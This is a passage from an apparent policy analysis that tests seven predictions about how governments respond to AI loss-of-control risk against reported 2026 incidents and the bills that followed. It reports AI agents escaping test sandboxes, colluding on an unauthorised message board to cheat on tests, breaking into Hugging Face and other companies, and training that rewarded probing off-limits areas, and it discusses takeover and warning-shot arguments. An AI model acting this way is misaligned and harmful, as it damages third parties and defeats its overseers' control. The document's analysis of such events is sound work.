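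It is also unclear how much harm the successes prevented, if any. No recombinant epidemic occurred, but later experiments suggested that most of the feared organisms were harmless, so the rules may have prevented nothing. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge Asilomar by what scientists learned afterwards. He is right if the question is whether its decisions were reasonable, but one cannot then use the absence of an epidemic as evidence that the rules worked.

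## What do the theories predict for loss-of-control risk?

Scholars explained what governments did about recombinant DNA, asteroids and oil spills after they knew how each case had turned out. Prediction is harder, but governments have only begun to deal with loss of control, so scholars can still attempt it there. The theories imply at least seven predictions that are specific enough to be proven wrong.

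### What Perry and Uuk expected

Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, made an early attempt to apply these theories to catastrophic AI risk, three years before ChatGPT. They complained that people worried about such risks had proposed many policies, from research funding to global surveillance, but had hardly studied how governments adopt them. Their essay states some expectations but makes no dated forecasts, and it ends with more than 30 questions.

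They doubted that many organised groups would form around AI risks, which seemed remote, abstract and uncertain. They thought wide discussion would have to wait for a focusing event, such as a computer program's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which caused no harm. Even after such an event, advocates would have to compete with people offering easier or less costly policies, and might get very few chances. For example, President Bill Clinton made health reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but his administration failed to pass a bill and the opportunity passed.

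Perry and Uuk also used political scientist Theodore Lowi's classification of policies to argue that a policy's type affects the political conflict over it. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would move money between social classes, so it would probably become a national controversy. Safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and companies.

Some of the theories' predictions have held up. ChatGPT had roughly the effect they predicted for a focusing event, and safety rules became law well before any compensation for lost jobs. The predictions about organised groups were too pessimistic, at least for experts. AI safety researchers later helped draft European rules, although they still lack a membership comparable to a trade union's.

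### Seven predictions

The predictions cover roughly the year after the public first sees an AI agent escape its operators' control, assuming nobody is killed. A disaster with many deaths would probably have different effects.

#### 1. Governments will recast the risk as one they already handle, above all cyber security

Officials can act fastest on a problem within their mandate, so they have a reason to describe a new problem as an old one. For example, an AI agent that enters someone else's computer without permission does what hacking laws forbid people to do, and security agencies already deal with intrusions. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues point out in *During Disaster* (2021) that many laws passed after disasters only add money to existing programmes.

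The description also affects the remedy. In an example from Perry and Uuk, a city that sees disabled people's access to transport as a transport problem can buy special vans. If the city sees access as a civil right, it has to make costly changes to its buses and subways. Similarly, officials who see an escaped agent as a hacker will tell everyone to update their software. If they see a loss of control, they have to ask why the developer could not direct its own system.

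Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, made a related prediction in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagined a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and ask to be left alone to build better AI for defence. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar prediction about the response to a cyberattack.

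#### 2. The first duties will be cheap ones, such as reporting, testing and shutdown plans

Officials tend to choose remedies that are ready and affordable. Reports, tests and shutdown plans cost a large developer little, and the leading companies already had versions of them. A limit on development, such as a cap on the computing power used for training, would cost a few rich companies a lot of money. They would fight it hard, and politicians who fear losing a race with China would probably help them. The power to order a shutdown isn't cheap either, because it could take a company's main product off the market.

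California and the EU had already imposed light duties before the incidents of 2026, so only new duties can test the prediction. A light first duty also doesn't show what will follow. Perry and Uuk describe "salami tactics", in which advocates get agreement to a policy in small steps because each step seems less risky than the whole. For example, an advocate of strict limits might start by asking for a report.

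#### 3. The first owners will be agencies that deal with consequences, not with how developers train models

Governments usually give a new job to agencies that already have staff and powers for something similar. Most governments have many officials who respond to break-ins, power cuts and other emergencies, but few who understand how an AI model learns. Under California's law, for instance, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's emergency office.

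Which agency owns a problem matters because agencies ask the questions they know how to answer. Once Americans treated drink-driving as a matter for the police, they paid less attention to car design. An emergency agency that owned loss-of-control risk would learn a lot about restoring a payment system after an AI agent disrupted it, but perhaps nothing about why the agent did so. This prediction is mainly about governments outside the EU, because the EU's AI Office can already examine models.

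#### 4. Developers will describe an accident or a misconfiguration, critics will describe negligence, and the critics' account will lead to liability proposals

Most of this follows from Stone's table. DeLeo and colleagues report that claims that nobody could have foreseen an event are consistently influential. Developers would find it awkward to claim this after their own earlier warnings, so they are more likely to say that somebody chose a wrong setting in one test. They would be admitting carelessness, but suggesting that an engineer can fix the problem quickly and that nothing is wrong with how the company trains its models.

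Critics can reply that a company that knew the danger should have checked the setting. Courts have long experience with negligence, so a legislator who accepts this reply may well propose that developers pay for the damage. The prediction of liability is less certain than the prediction of blame, because critics might prefer inspections or a ban.

#### 5. An incident will produce lasting change only where organised groups hold ready proposals

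This prediction rests mainly on Birkland's contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes. DeLeo and colleagues add that the opportunity lasts only about as long as the public and the media pay attention to the disaster and the recovery, which leaves little time to write a proposal from scratch.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the American invasion of Iraq as an example. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the September 11 attacks, and they used the attacks to justify the invasion although Iraq had little to do with them. A small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in the same way, but only if people in government were already prepared. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an online essay, says that almost nobody is working on what to do if a warning comes.

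An incident may not change the law even when proposals are ready. After American school shootings, rival groups promote different explanations and remedies, and the law often stays the same. The theories predict only that any lasting measure will have had an organised group behind it. Even this could be trivially true, since somebody has proposed nearly every measure. A proposal should therefore count as ready only if an organisation had published a reasonably complete draft before the incident.

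#### 6. Existing committees and agencies will resist a new body

A new AI agency would compete with existing ones for money, staff and attention, and the committees that oversee those agencies would lose some influence. Few voters care how government divides up its work, so the officials who would lose out have a good chance of blocking the new agency.

There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. An agency head who expects the next escape to end badly may be glad to let somebody else take the job. A large enough shock can also overcome resistance, as the quick creation of the Transportation Security Administration showed.

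#### 7. Problems with nearer victims will take most of the legislative time

A permanent loss of control has no victims yet who can testify, whereas people whose faces appear in fake nudes or whose electricity bills have doubled can testify, complain and vote. Perry and Uuk note that many policymakers look no further than the next election, which makes it easier to put off action on distant harms. An incident would produce some victims, such as the companies whose computers the agent entered, but they would arouse less sympathy than injured children.

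Researchers could test the prediction by counting hearings, bills that leave committee, and votes. The nearer problems combined would almost certainly get more of these than loss of control, so comparing it with each problem separately would be fairer. Researchers should also record how much attention to loss of control changes. If loss of control went from one AI hearing in fifty to one in five, the prediction would still come true, but reporting only that would leave out the most interesting result.

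### How each prediction could fail

| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recast as cyber security | Officials mostly describe an intrusion and give the work to security agencies | Officials treat the developer's lack of control as a separate problem with its own rules |
| 2. Cheap duties first | The first new duties concern reports, tests or plans | A government starts by capping, licensing or halting development |
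| 3. Owners who deal with consequences | Police, security or emergency agencies lead the response | Outside the EU, an agency with powers over training leads it |
| 4. Accident against negligence | Each side tells the expected story, and liability bills cite the critics' version | A developer blames its own training methods, or critics show little interest in liability |
| 5. Ready proposals | Organised groups had published drafts of the measures that last | A measure that nobody had drafted beforehand is still in force two years later |
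| 6. Resistance to a new body | Committees and agencies argue for extending existing powers instead | A legislature quickly creates a strong new body with little opposition from existing ones |
| 7. Nearer victims | Most nearer problems each get more hearings and votes | Loss of control gets more than most of them |

Three of the seven predictions, those about cyber security, the first owners and resistance to a new body, depend on the argument about mandates, so they will probably all be right or all be wrong. Two others, that duties will cost little to meet and that nearer victims will get more time, would give problem-definition theory little support if they came true. Almost anyone who has watched a legislature would expect both, and someone who thinks that companies control policy would also expect the low-cost duties.

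### Where the theories disagree

The theories give conflicting predictions about whether the novelty of loss of control makes governments more or less likely to take it up. Under Birkland's definition, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, a focusing event must be sudden and relatively rare, but it need only reveal the possibility of future harm. The first escape of an AI agent could therefore qualify even if it did no damage. But officials are less likely to have a remedy ready for a novel problem, and May and colleagues would expect them to deal with the unfamiliar event in a familiar way.

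Some people deny that the risk is new in any important sense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so does not require drastic policies. A government that accepts their definition would have good reason to leave an escaped agent to its cybersecurity agency, so prediction 1 could come true without anyone having made a mistake.

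Researchers and commentators disagree more sharply about repeated incidents. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event tends not to open a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the reverse. They think that AI systems trying a little harder to escape won't be news, and that a more competent attempt later will be seen as an old story. Both could be right about different hazards. Every serious flood leaves people with houses to repair, but reporters may lose interest by the third harmless escape. Researchers could test which pattern applies to AI by comparing the number of hearings and new measures that follow the first and third incidents.

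Warnings from AI companies also have conflicting effects. Knaggård's work suggests that developers should be effective at drawing attention to the risk, because they know the technology and can get meetings with ministers. But people who agree with Andrew Ng will see the warnings as an attempt to burden smaller rivals. Perry and Uuk had feared that companies would dismiss superintelligence out of self-interest, as tobacco companies had disputed the evidence on cancer, but several leading developers began to issue the warnings themselves.

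An incident probably makes people more likely both to believe the companies' warnings and to blame the companies, since they were right about the danger but failed to prevent it. A warning is also more credible when the company gives something up, such as by delaying a profitable model, than when it calls a new model frighteningly powerful on the day it goes on sale.

#### Three Mile Island or COVID-19?

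The sharpest disagreement about how governments would react comes from two posts from 2022. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. Governments had not even agreed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although few people do them and no large industry depends on them. Soares saw little reason to expect better with AI, where the economic interests are enormous and the argument is more abstract.

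Four months earlier, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, had objected to a similar comparison. lc argued that people see a pandemic as a natural event, but could blame the industry for a disaster at an AI company. lc added that the accident at Three Mile Island may not have killed anyone, yet it led to rules that made new American reactors too expensive to build.

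Stone would agree with lc that a culprit is important, and if lc is right, governments may skip the cheap duties of prediction 2. But both historical examples are weaker than they look. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. And in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end or suspend funding for some dangerous virus research, so there was a response to the pandemic, but it was late and partial.

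The posts also imagine events larger than an escape without casualties. lc had in mind millions of deaths that the media could blame on a technology company. One reader agreed that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation, but worried that small disasters were more likely and would not bring it. So a mild reaction to an agent that breaks into a few companies would not show that lc was wrong.

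### Could the first disaster come too late?

All seven predictions assume that governments can still make policy after an incident. In the historical cases they always could, because even the worst disaster left most people and institutions intact. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the overuse of shared resources. Fishermen who empty a lake can learn from the experience and agree on limits, but people neglect and mismanage very rare catastrophes and may get no such experience to learn from.

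Yudkowsky and Soares think this applies to AI in an extreme form. They point out that the harm an AI does would not grow in proportion to its capability. A system weak enough for people to stop will do only limited harm, so officials will see a limited problem. A system capable of taking control permanently will not make a clumsy attempt first, because it would know that people might stop it. There may therefore be no event that is both alarming enough to change policy and mild enough to survive.

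They also doubt that people would learn much from a survivable accident. When a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling pipe. They changed the design, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to its cause in that way, and they usually retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

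The argument depends heavily on the gap between harmless and unstoppable systems being narrow. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that this assumption is weaker than it used to be, because AI systems have turned out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others, and progress may be gradual. A system could be skilled enough to break into a bank but too careless to hide the break-in. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching a model in an unmistakable attempt to subvert its security and escape would be an adequate warning, but it doesn't claim that this is likely to happen.

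People can also learn how to contain something without fully understanding it. The scientists at Asilomar knew very little about which organisms were dangerous, but they still worked out which laboratories should handle them. Similarly, a developer that cannot explain why an agent escaped can still find out how it got out and whether the developer's monitoring detected it. This is less than NASA learned from Apollo 1, and it may not help against a much more capable system that finds a different way out.

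If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the predictions could all come true after small incidents and we still wouldn't know whether governments were ready for a large one. Governments could not count on disasters to put the decisive policies on the agenda. They would have to rely on persistent experts and measurements of what AI systems can do, as they did with asteroids. The argument implies that waiting for a disaster is a bad plan, but governments may still be able to prepare in time, since those in Europe and California have already acted without one.

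### Which predictions came before the events

Most of the theories behind the seven predictions are decades old, but the predictions in this form date from late 2026, when the rogue-agent incidents were already known. The table lists the closest earlier statements about AI.

| Prediction | Closest version published before 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Recast as cyber security | Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to blame a disaster on something other than superintelligence, but used the example of a bioweapon |
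| 2. Cheap duties first | Perry and Uuk said that costly proposals lose to easier ones, without naming the duties |
| 3. Owners who deal with consequences | None known |
| 4. Accident against negligence | lc expected the public to blame the company, but did not predict liability bills |
| 5. Ready proposals | Yudkowsky and Soares, in nearly the same form |
| 6. Resistance to a new body | None known |
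| 7. Nearer victims | Perry and Uuk expected few organised groups to form around remote risks, but did not predict how legislators would use their time |

The events of 2026 therefore provide something close to a fair test only for the prediction about ready proposals. Hindsight may have influenced which other predictions were chosen and how they were worded. For instance, Stone's theory predicts a story of accident, but nothing in it suggests the word "misconfiguration". Kingdon's theory could just as easily have produced the opposite of prediction 6, since advocates sometimes have a proposal for a new agency ready.

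A successful prediction made with hindsight shows only that the theory is compatible with what happened, while a failed one is more informative because its writer could have left it out. Several predictions are real forecasts because they concern outcomes that were still unknown in late 2026, such as how long any new duties would last and what the Congress that meets in January 2027 would do about liability.

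## Did the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 bear out the predictions?

The seven predictions cover the year that began in July 2026, so they could not yet be fully scored in early December. By then, four AI developers had admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' computers, members of Congress had responded with a series of bills, and voters had elected a new Congress. These events are enough to check some of the predictions and provide early evidence on others.

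### What the agents did

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they found a way to reach it and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

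*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what researchers at two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, learned from the agents' records for one week in July. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its account of the incident.

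The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when in fact they had access. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. One got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Another published harmful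 software that ran on 15 real computers. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

All three cases involved Irregular, a firm that AI developers hire to test their models. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during testing. Irregular had run that test. The Google case became public in the autumn. According to a news report that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog, Google's Gemini model had entered protected systems at three companies in May during a test by Irregular, and had ended each intrusion after determining that the systems were real.

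Google's agents and at least one of Anthropic's had broken into real companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Those earlier intrusions had no political effect at the time because the public didn't know about them. Hugging Face turned a technical failure into a focusing event by detecting and announcing the attack.

### Who or what was to blame

OpenAI first explained that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. This is close to what Stone calls a mechanical cause, since the agents pursued a goal the company had set, but by means it had not wanted.

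Hugging Face, the victim, declined to accuse anyone. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as The Record reported. An employee who helped write its technical analysis said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Stone would expect a victim to present the harm as intentional. But Hugging Face was working with OpenAI on the repairs, and Delangue used the incident to make a different argument. OpenAI's announcement quotes him as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business is sharing AI models openly, so he looks like an advocate attaching a remedy he already favoured to a new problem.

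Anthropic blamed the test setup, writing that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and machines around the model. Anthropic attributed the internet access to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It listed precautions both companies could have taken, such as checking the connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran, and promised to fix these gaps "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

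Meta put more of the blame on the contractor. Its spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had "inadvertently" given a model internet access (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). Irregular replied that nothing that happened amounted to a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action"; a sandbox is the sealed environment in which developers test a model. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* pointed out that Irregular's reply fits badly with Anthropic's own description of a model that went to "extensive lengths" to publish its software. Irregular also declined to say whether other clients had had the same problem, though Google's disclosure later showed that at least one had.

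The contractor's error was only part of the cause. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular essentially left internet access open. But the developers had chosen to switch off safeguards for those tests, and Anthropic admits that nobody was watching closely enough to notice. The error doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI ran that test itself and its agents had to force their way out.

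OpenAI's second explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), went further than its first. Published on 26 August, it called the attack a "warning shot" and described several habits that had contributed to it, including cheating on tasks and refusing to give up on impossible ones. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment during training, and that the training had then rewarded some of this probing. The company wrote that these rewards "may have contributed" to the attack.

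The same investigation produced evidence that critics could use to accuse OpenAI of negligence. In late May, an internal team had seen one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. In a passage quoted by Axios, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

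Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a hearing in September that AI agents are a product, and that "if you make that product in a reckless kind of way" and it does serious harm, you should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his examples were a crashed hospital emergency room and a bank that shuts down, neither of which had happened.

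Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, blamed AI development as a whole. He told the Senate in December that it was "insane to continue building a rapidly expanding technology" that many experts say nobody can control, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

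| Explanation | Who gave it | Remedy it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Badly configured tests | Anthropic | Check connections, monitor tests, vet contractors |
| A contractor's error | Meta | Better containment at testing firms; Irregular cut off internet access |
| Training that rewarded cheating | OpenAI, in August | Stricter requirements on models' behaviour during development, more monitoring |
| Negligence | Hawley | Lawsuits and criminal penalties |
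| An industry moving too fast | Sanders | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |

According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have the worst ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This would help decide between these explanations. So far the evidence for bad training and for missed warnings at OpenAI is fairly strong, partly because the company supplied it against its own interest. The evidence that competition caused the carelessness is much weaker. The joint investigation by METR and Redwood did not cover the company's safeguards, let alone why its managers had accepted them. Sanders can reply that he doesn't need this evidence, because he argues that nobody can control such systems, however patiently they build them.

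### Bills, a hearing and an accord

Congress was already worried about AI before July, but more members had a bill afterward. In April, the Republican Eli Crane asked guests at a House subcommittee's round table whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Anthropic had just announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release.

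The table lists the main measures. Many of the details come from Crowell & Moring's survey of 18 November.

| Measure | Sponsors | Tool | Proposed owner | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders to suspend a model | Commerce Department | Introduced in June; Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Duty to keep a means of shutdown; shutdown orders | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced 23 July |
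| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Standards for finding and controlling agents on a network | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Introduced in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban on release; pause in advanced development | A new federal agency | Introduced in September |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Lawsuits over hacking by agents | Courts | Proposed |
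| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan (D) | Lawsuits over hacking by agents | Courts | Proposed |
| White House accord | President Trump and six chief executives | Internal controls and audits | The companies | Signed 29 September; voluntary |

Congress had passed none of the bills by 4 December, when AP reported that there was no clear consensus even on which ideas a final law should contain.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's first announcement and said the attack showed why it was needed, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. The orders are meant for systems that can cause "catastrophic harm", so a break-in that injured nobody might well not qualify.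 An order could also come too late, because somebody must first know that it is needed, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, about a week after the main intrusion.

Gottheimer said that the Stop Rogue AI Act "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The bill's standards would help a hospital or a power company find out which agents are running on its network and cut them off, which might have helped Hugging Face. Despite the bill's name, they would do little about leaks from a developer's test environment.

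The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, speed up AI research and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already shown the first ability. If a court read the criteria loosely, the bill's ban could cover systems far weaker than what most people mean by superintelligence.

#### Hawley's hearing

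The Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which Hawley chairs, held the chamber's main hearing on the incidents on 30 September. The day before, Hawley announced a bill, apparently the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user who deploys an agent to commit crimes.

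Hawley had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who did not come. The other Republicans mostly talked about staying ahead of China, and the Democrats wanted compulsory safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws might be of limited use because prosecutors have to prove intent, a requirement written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to show that the developer was careless. Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wanted compulsory evaluations while a company is still developing a model and using it internally.

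Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted a different bill that he and Hawley had sponsored. Under that bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control.

#### The president's response

Trump met AI executives on the day Hawley announced his bill. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that he called "morally binding". It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and describes layers of controls and audits that companies should adopt. In Gusfield's terms, the accord gives political responsibility to the companies that bear much of the causal responsibility. It leaves room for regulation later.

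On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Such an appointment can coordinate agencies that already have powers, but it cannot impose new legal duties on developers.

#### Investigations under existing law

Prosecutors and regulators could act without waiting for Congress. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to keep its documents. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so it should not count as a response.

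The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents needed no new law either.

### Which proposals were ready in July?

Under the rule set for prediction 5, a proposal was ready only if an organisation had published a reasonably complete draft before the incident. The FRONTIER Act clearly qualifies, because Obernolte introduced it in June. So does the Energy Department bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal first introduced in September 2025. Hawley's interest in liability also predates the attack. In September 2025, he and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue AI developers under product liability law, mainly to address chatbots that harm children.

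The Kill Switch Act is harder to classify. At least part of the text probably existed beforehand, because a bipartisan bill with supporting statements from advocacy groups takes more than two days to prepare. The idea was certainly older, since California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained it. But no published draft from before July is known, so the bill doesn't count under the rule.

The Stop Rogue AI Act and the superintelligence ban both date from September, but calls for a ban are older. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement that asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement was short, so Sanders and Casar had to supply the definitions that a bill needs, with the results described above.

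The ready proposal also changed once the policy window opened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. A draft that both parties had supported in June could therefore reach the new Congress as a Democratic bill.

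### The election and the select committee

On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January, they can choose which bills get hearings. They will still need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and many more to override a veto by Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the AI industry.

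House Democrats had been considering a select committee on AI since at least September, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A select committee is a temporary panel on one subject that can usually investigate and make recommendations but not send bills to the full House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. In November, some incoming committee leaders were working against the panel because they did not want it to take subjects from their committees, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

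Those leaders have a lot to protect. Zoe Lofgren, for instance, who is likely to chair the House science committee, has named AI one of her legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Her committee oversees most federal research. Nothing in that interview shows that she opposes a select committee, but a popular new panel would compete with hers for the same witnesses and credit.

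A better reason to oppose the panel is that Congress has tried AI working groups and new committees before, and they produced little beyond road maps and basic proposals. The House will probably settle the matter in January, when it adopts its rules (National Law Review, *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026).

Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, ran against Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought of the committee, and senators presumably had many other reasons for their votes.

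More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to find out quickly what caused each new incident and to advise Congress. The caucus had an easier start because it takes no authority from committee chairs: it has no jurisdiction and no power to demand documents.

### Scoring the seven predictions

Because the predictions drew on hindsight, their successes should count for less than their failures. It is also hard to tell how much of the political activity the incidents caused. The burst of proposals in September came at the height of the election campaign and followed a viral warning by a researcher who was leaving Anthropic. That warning may have prompted as much of the activity as the 700 agents did. One policy adviser told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that most politicians were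 hearing from an actual researcher for the first time.

#### 1. Recast as cyber security: mostly contradicted

Many officials described an intrusion. Hawley's hearing was about hacking, and the two liability bills cover only hacking. But the word politicians used most was "rogue", which implies that the system escaped its owner's direction. The Kill Switch Act concerns the ability to stop a system, and a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell lists loss of control over autonomous agents separately from dangerous cyber capabilities. Under the earlier table of tests, this counts against the prediction. Crowell & Moring, which was not testing the theory, classified the kill switch and the ban under frontier model safety and the liability bills under cybersecurity.

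The best example of recasting involved weapons rather than cyber security. People were frightened of machines that nobody could control. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz hoped for progress on a bill about catastrophic risks from AI, but the risks they named were nuclear and biological, which government has handled for decades. Recasting seems to occur as predicted, but it does not reliably turn the problem into one of cyber security.

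#### 2. Cheap duties first: too early, with a clear miss

There are no new American duties to examine. The accord would fit the predictions well if it were a duty, since it places little burden on the companies and they can leave it.

The reasoning behind the prediction held up less well, because it implied that limits on development would stay at the margins. Within ten weeks of the attack, members of both chambers had introduced a bill to pause advanced development. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan with a plan to ban superintelligence, and William Lawrence won a House seat there after calling for a pause. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier development, with a budget of at least a million dollars. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. AP reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to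 slow AI down. Lawler, who co-wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act, answered calls for a pause by saying that "a pause is not a safeguard".

Legislators proposed a wider range of remedies than problem-definition theory, at least in the version used here, predicted for an event that hurt nobody, though none of this makes a ban likely to pass. OpenAI delayed training runs and the release of its next model after the attack, a more expensive response than anything government had required.

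#### 3. Owners who deal with consequences: too early

No law had given an American agency the lead, and the signs are mixed. A disaster-management subcommittee held the hearing, one bill would put Homeland Security in charge of the kill switch, and state attorneys general sent the first legal demands. Other bills would give the work to Commerce, NIST or the Energy Department, whose work is closer to how developers build and test models.

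The choice of subcommittee is weaker evidence than it seems. Hawley cares about AI and held the hearing there because he chaired that panel. He might have held it in another subcommittee if he had chaired that one instead. His witnesses also discussed evaluations during development, which a panel interested only in consequences would not have asked to hear about.

#### 4. Accident against negligence: half supported

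Anthropic, Meta and Irregular all blamed a wrong setting, critics blamed recklessness, and at least two liability bills followed. The prediction about liability was the part more likely to fail, and it came true within three months. But Hawley had already spent a year wanting to make AI developers liable, so the incidents may have strengthened his argument rather than prompted it.

The other half of the prediction failed. It was to be counted as wrong if a developer blamed its own training methods, and OpenAI did this in August. OpenAI may have expected the investigators from METR and Redwood to publish something similar, or thought that candour would protect its reputation. Stone's theory does not explain well why an accused company would strengthen the accusation against itself.

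#### 5. Ready proposals: too early

The test concerns measures still in force two years later, and so far there are none to track. The FRONTIER Act has the advantages that are decisive according to the theory, including a full text, sponsors from both parties and support for its approach from audit specialists. If Congress passes some version of it, that will be a good example in the prediction's favor. A lasting law based on the Stop Rogue AI Act would count against the prediction, unless an earlier draft of that act is found.

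#### 6. Resistance to a new body: supported so far, on thin evidence

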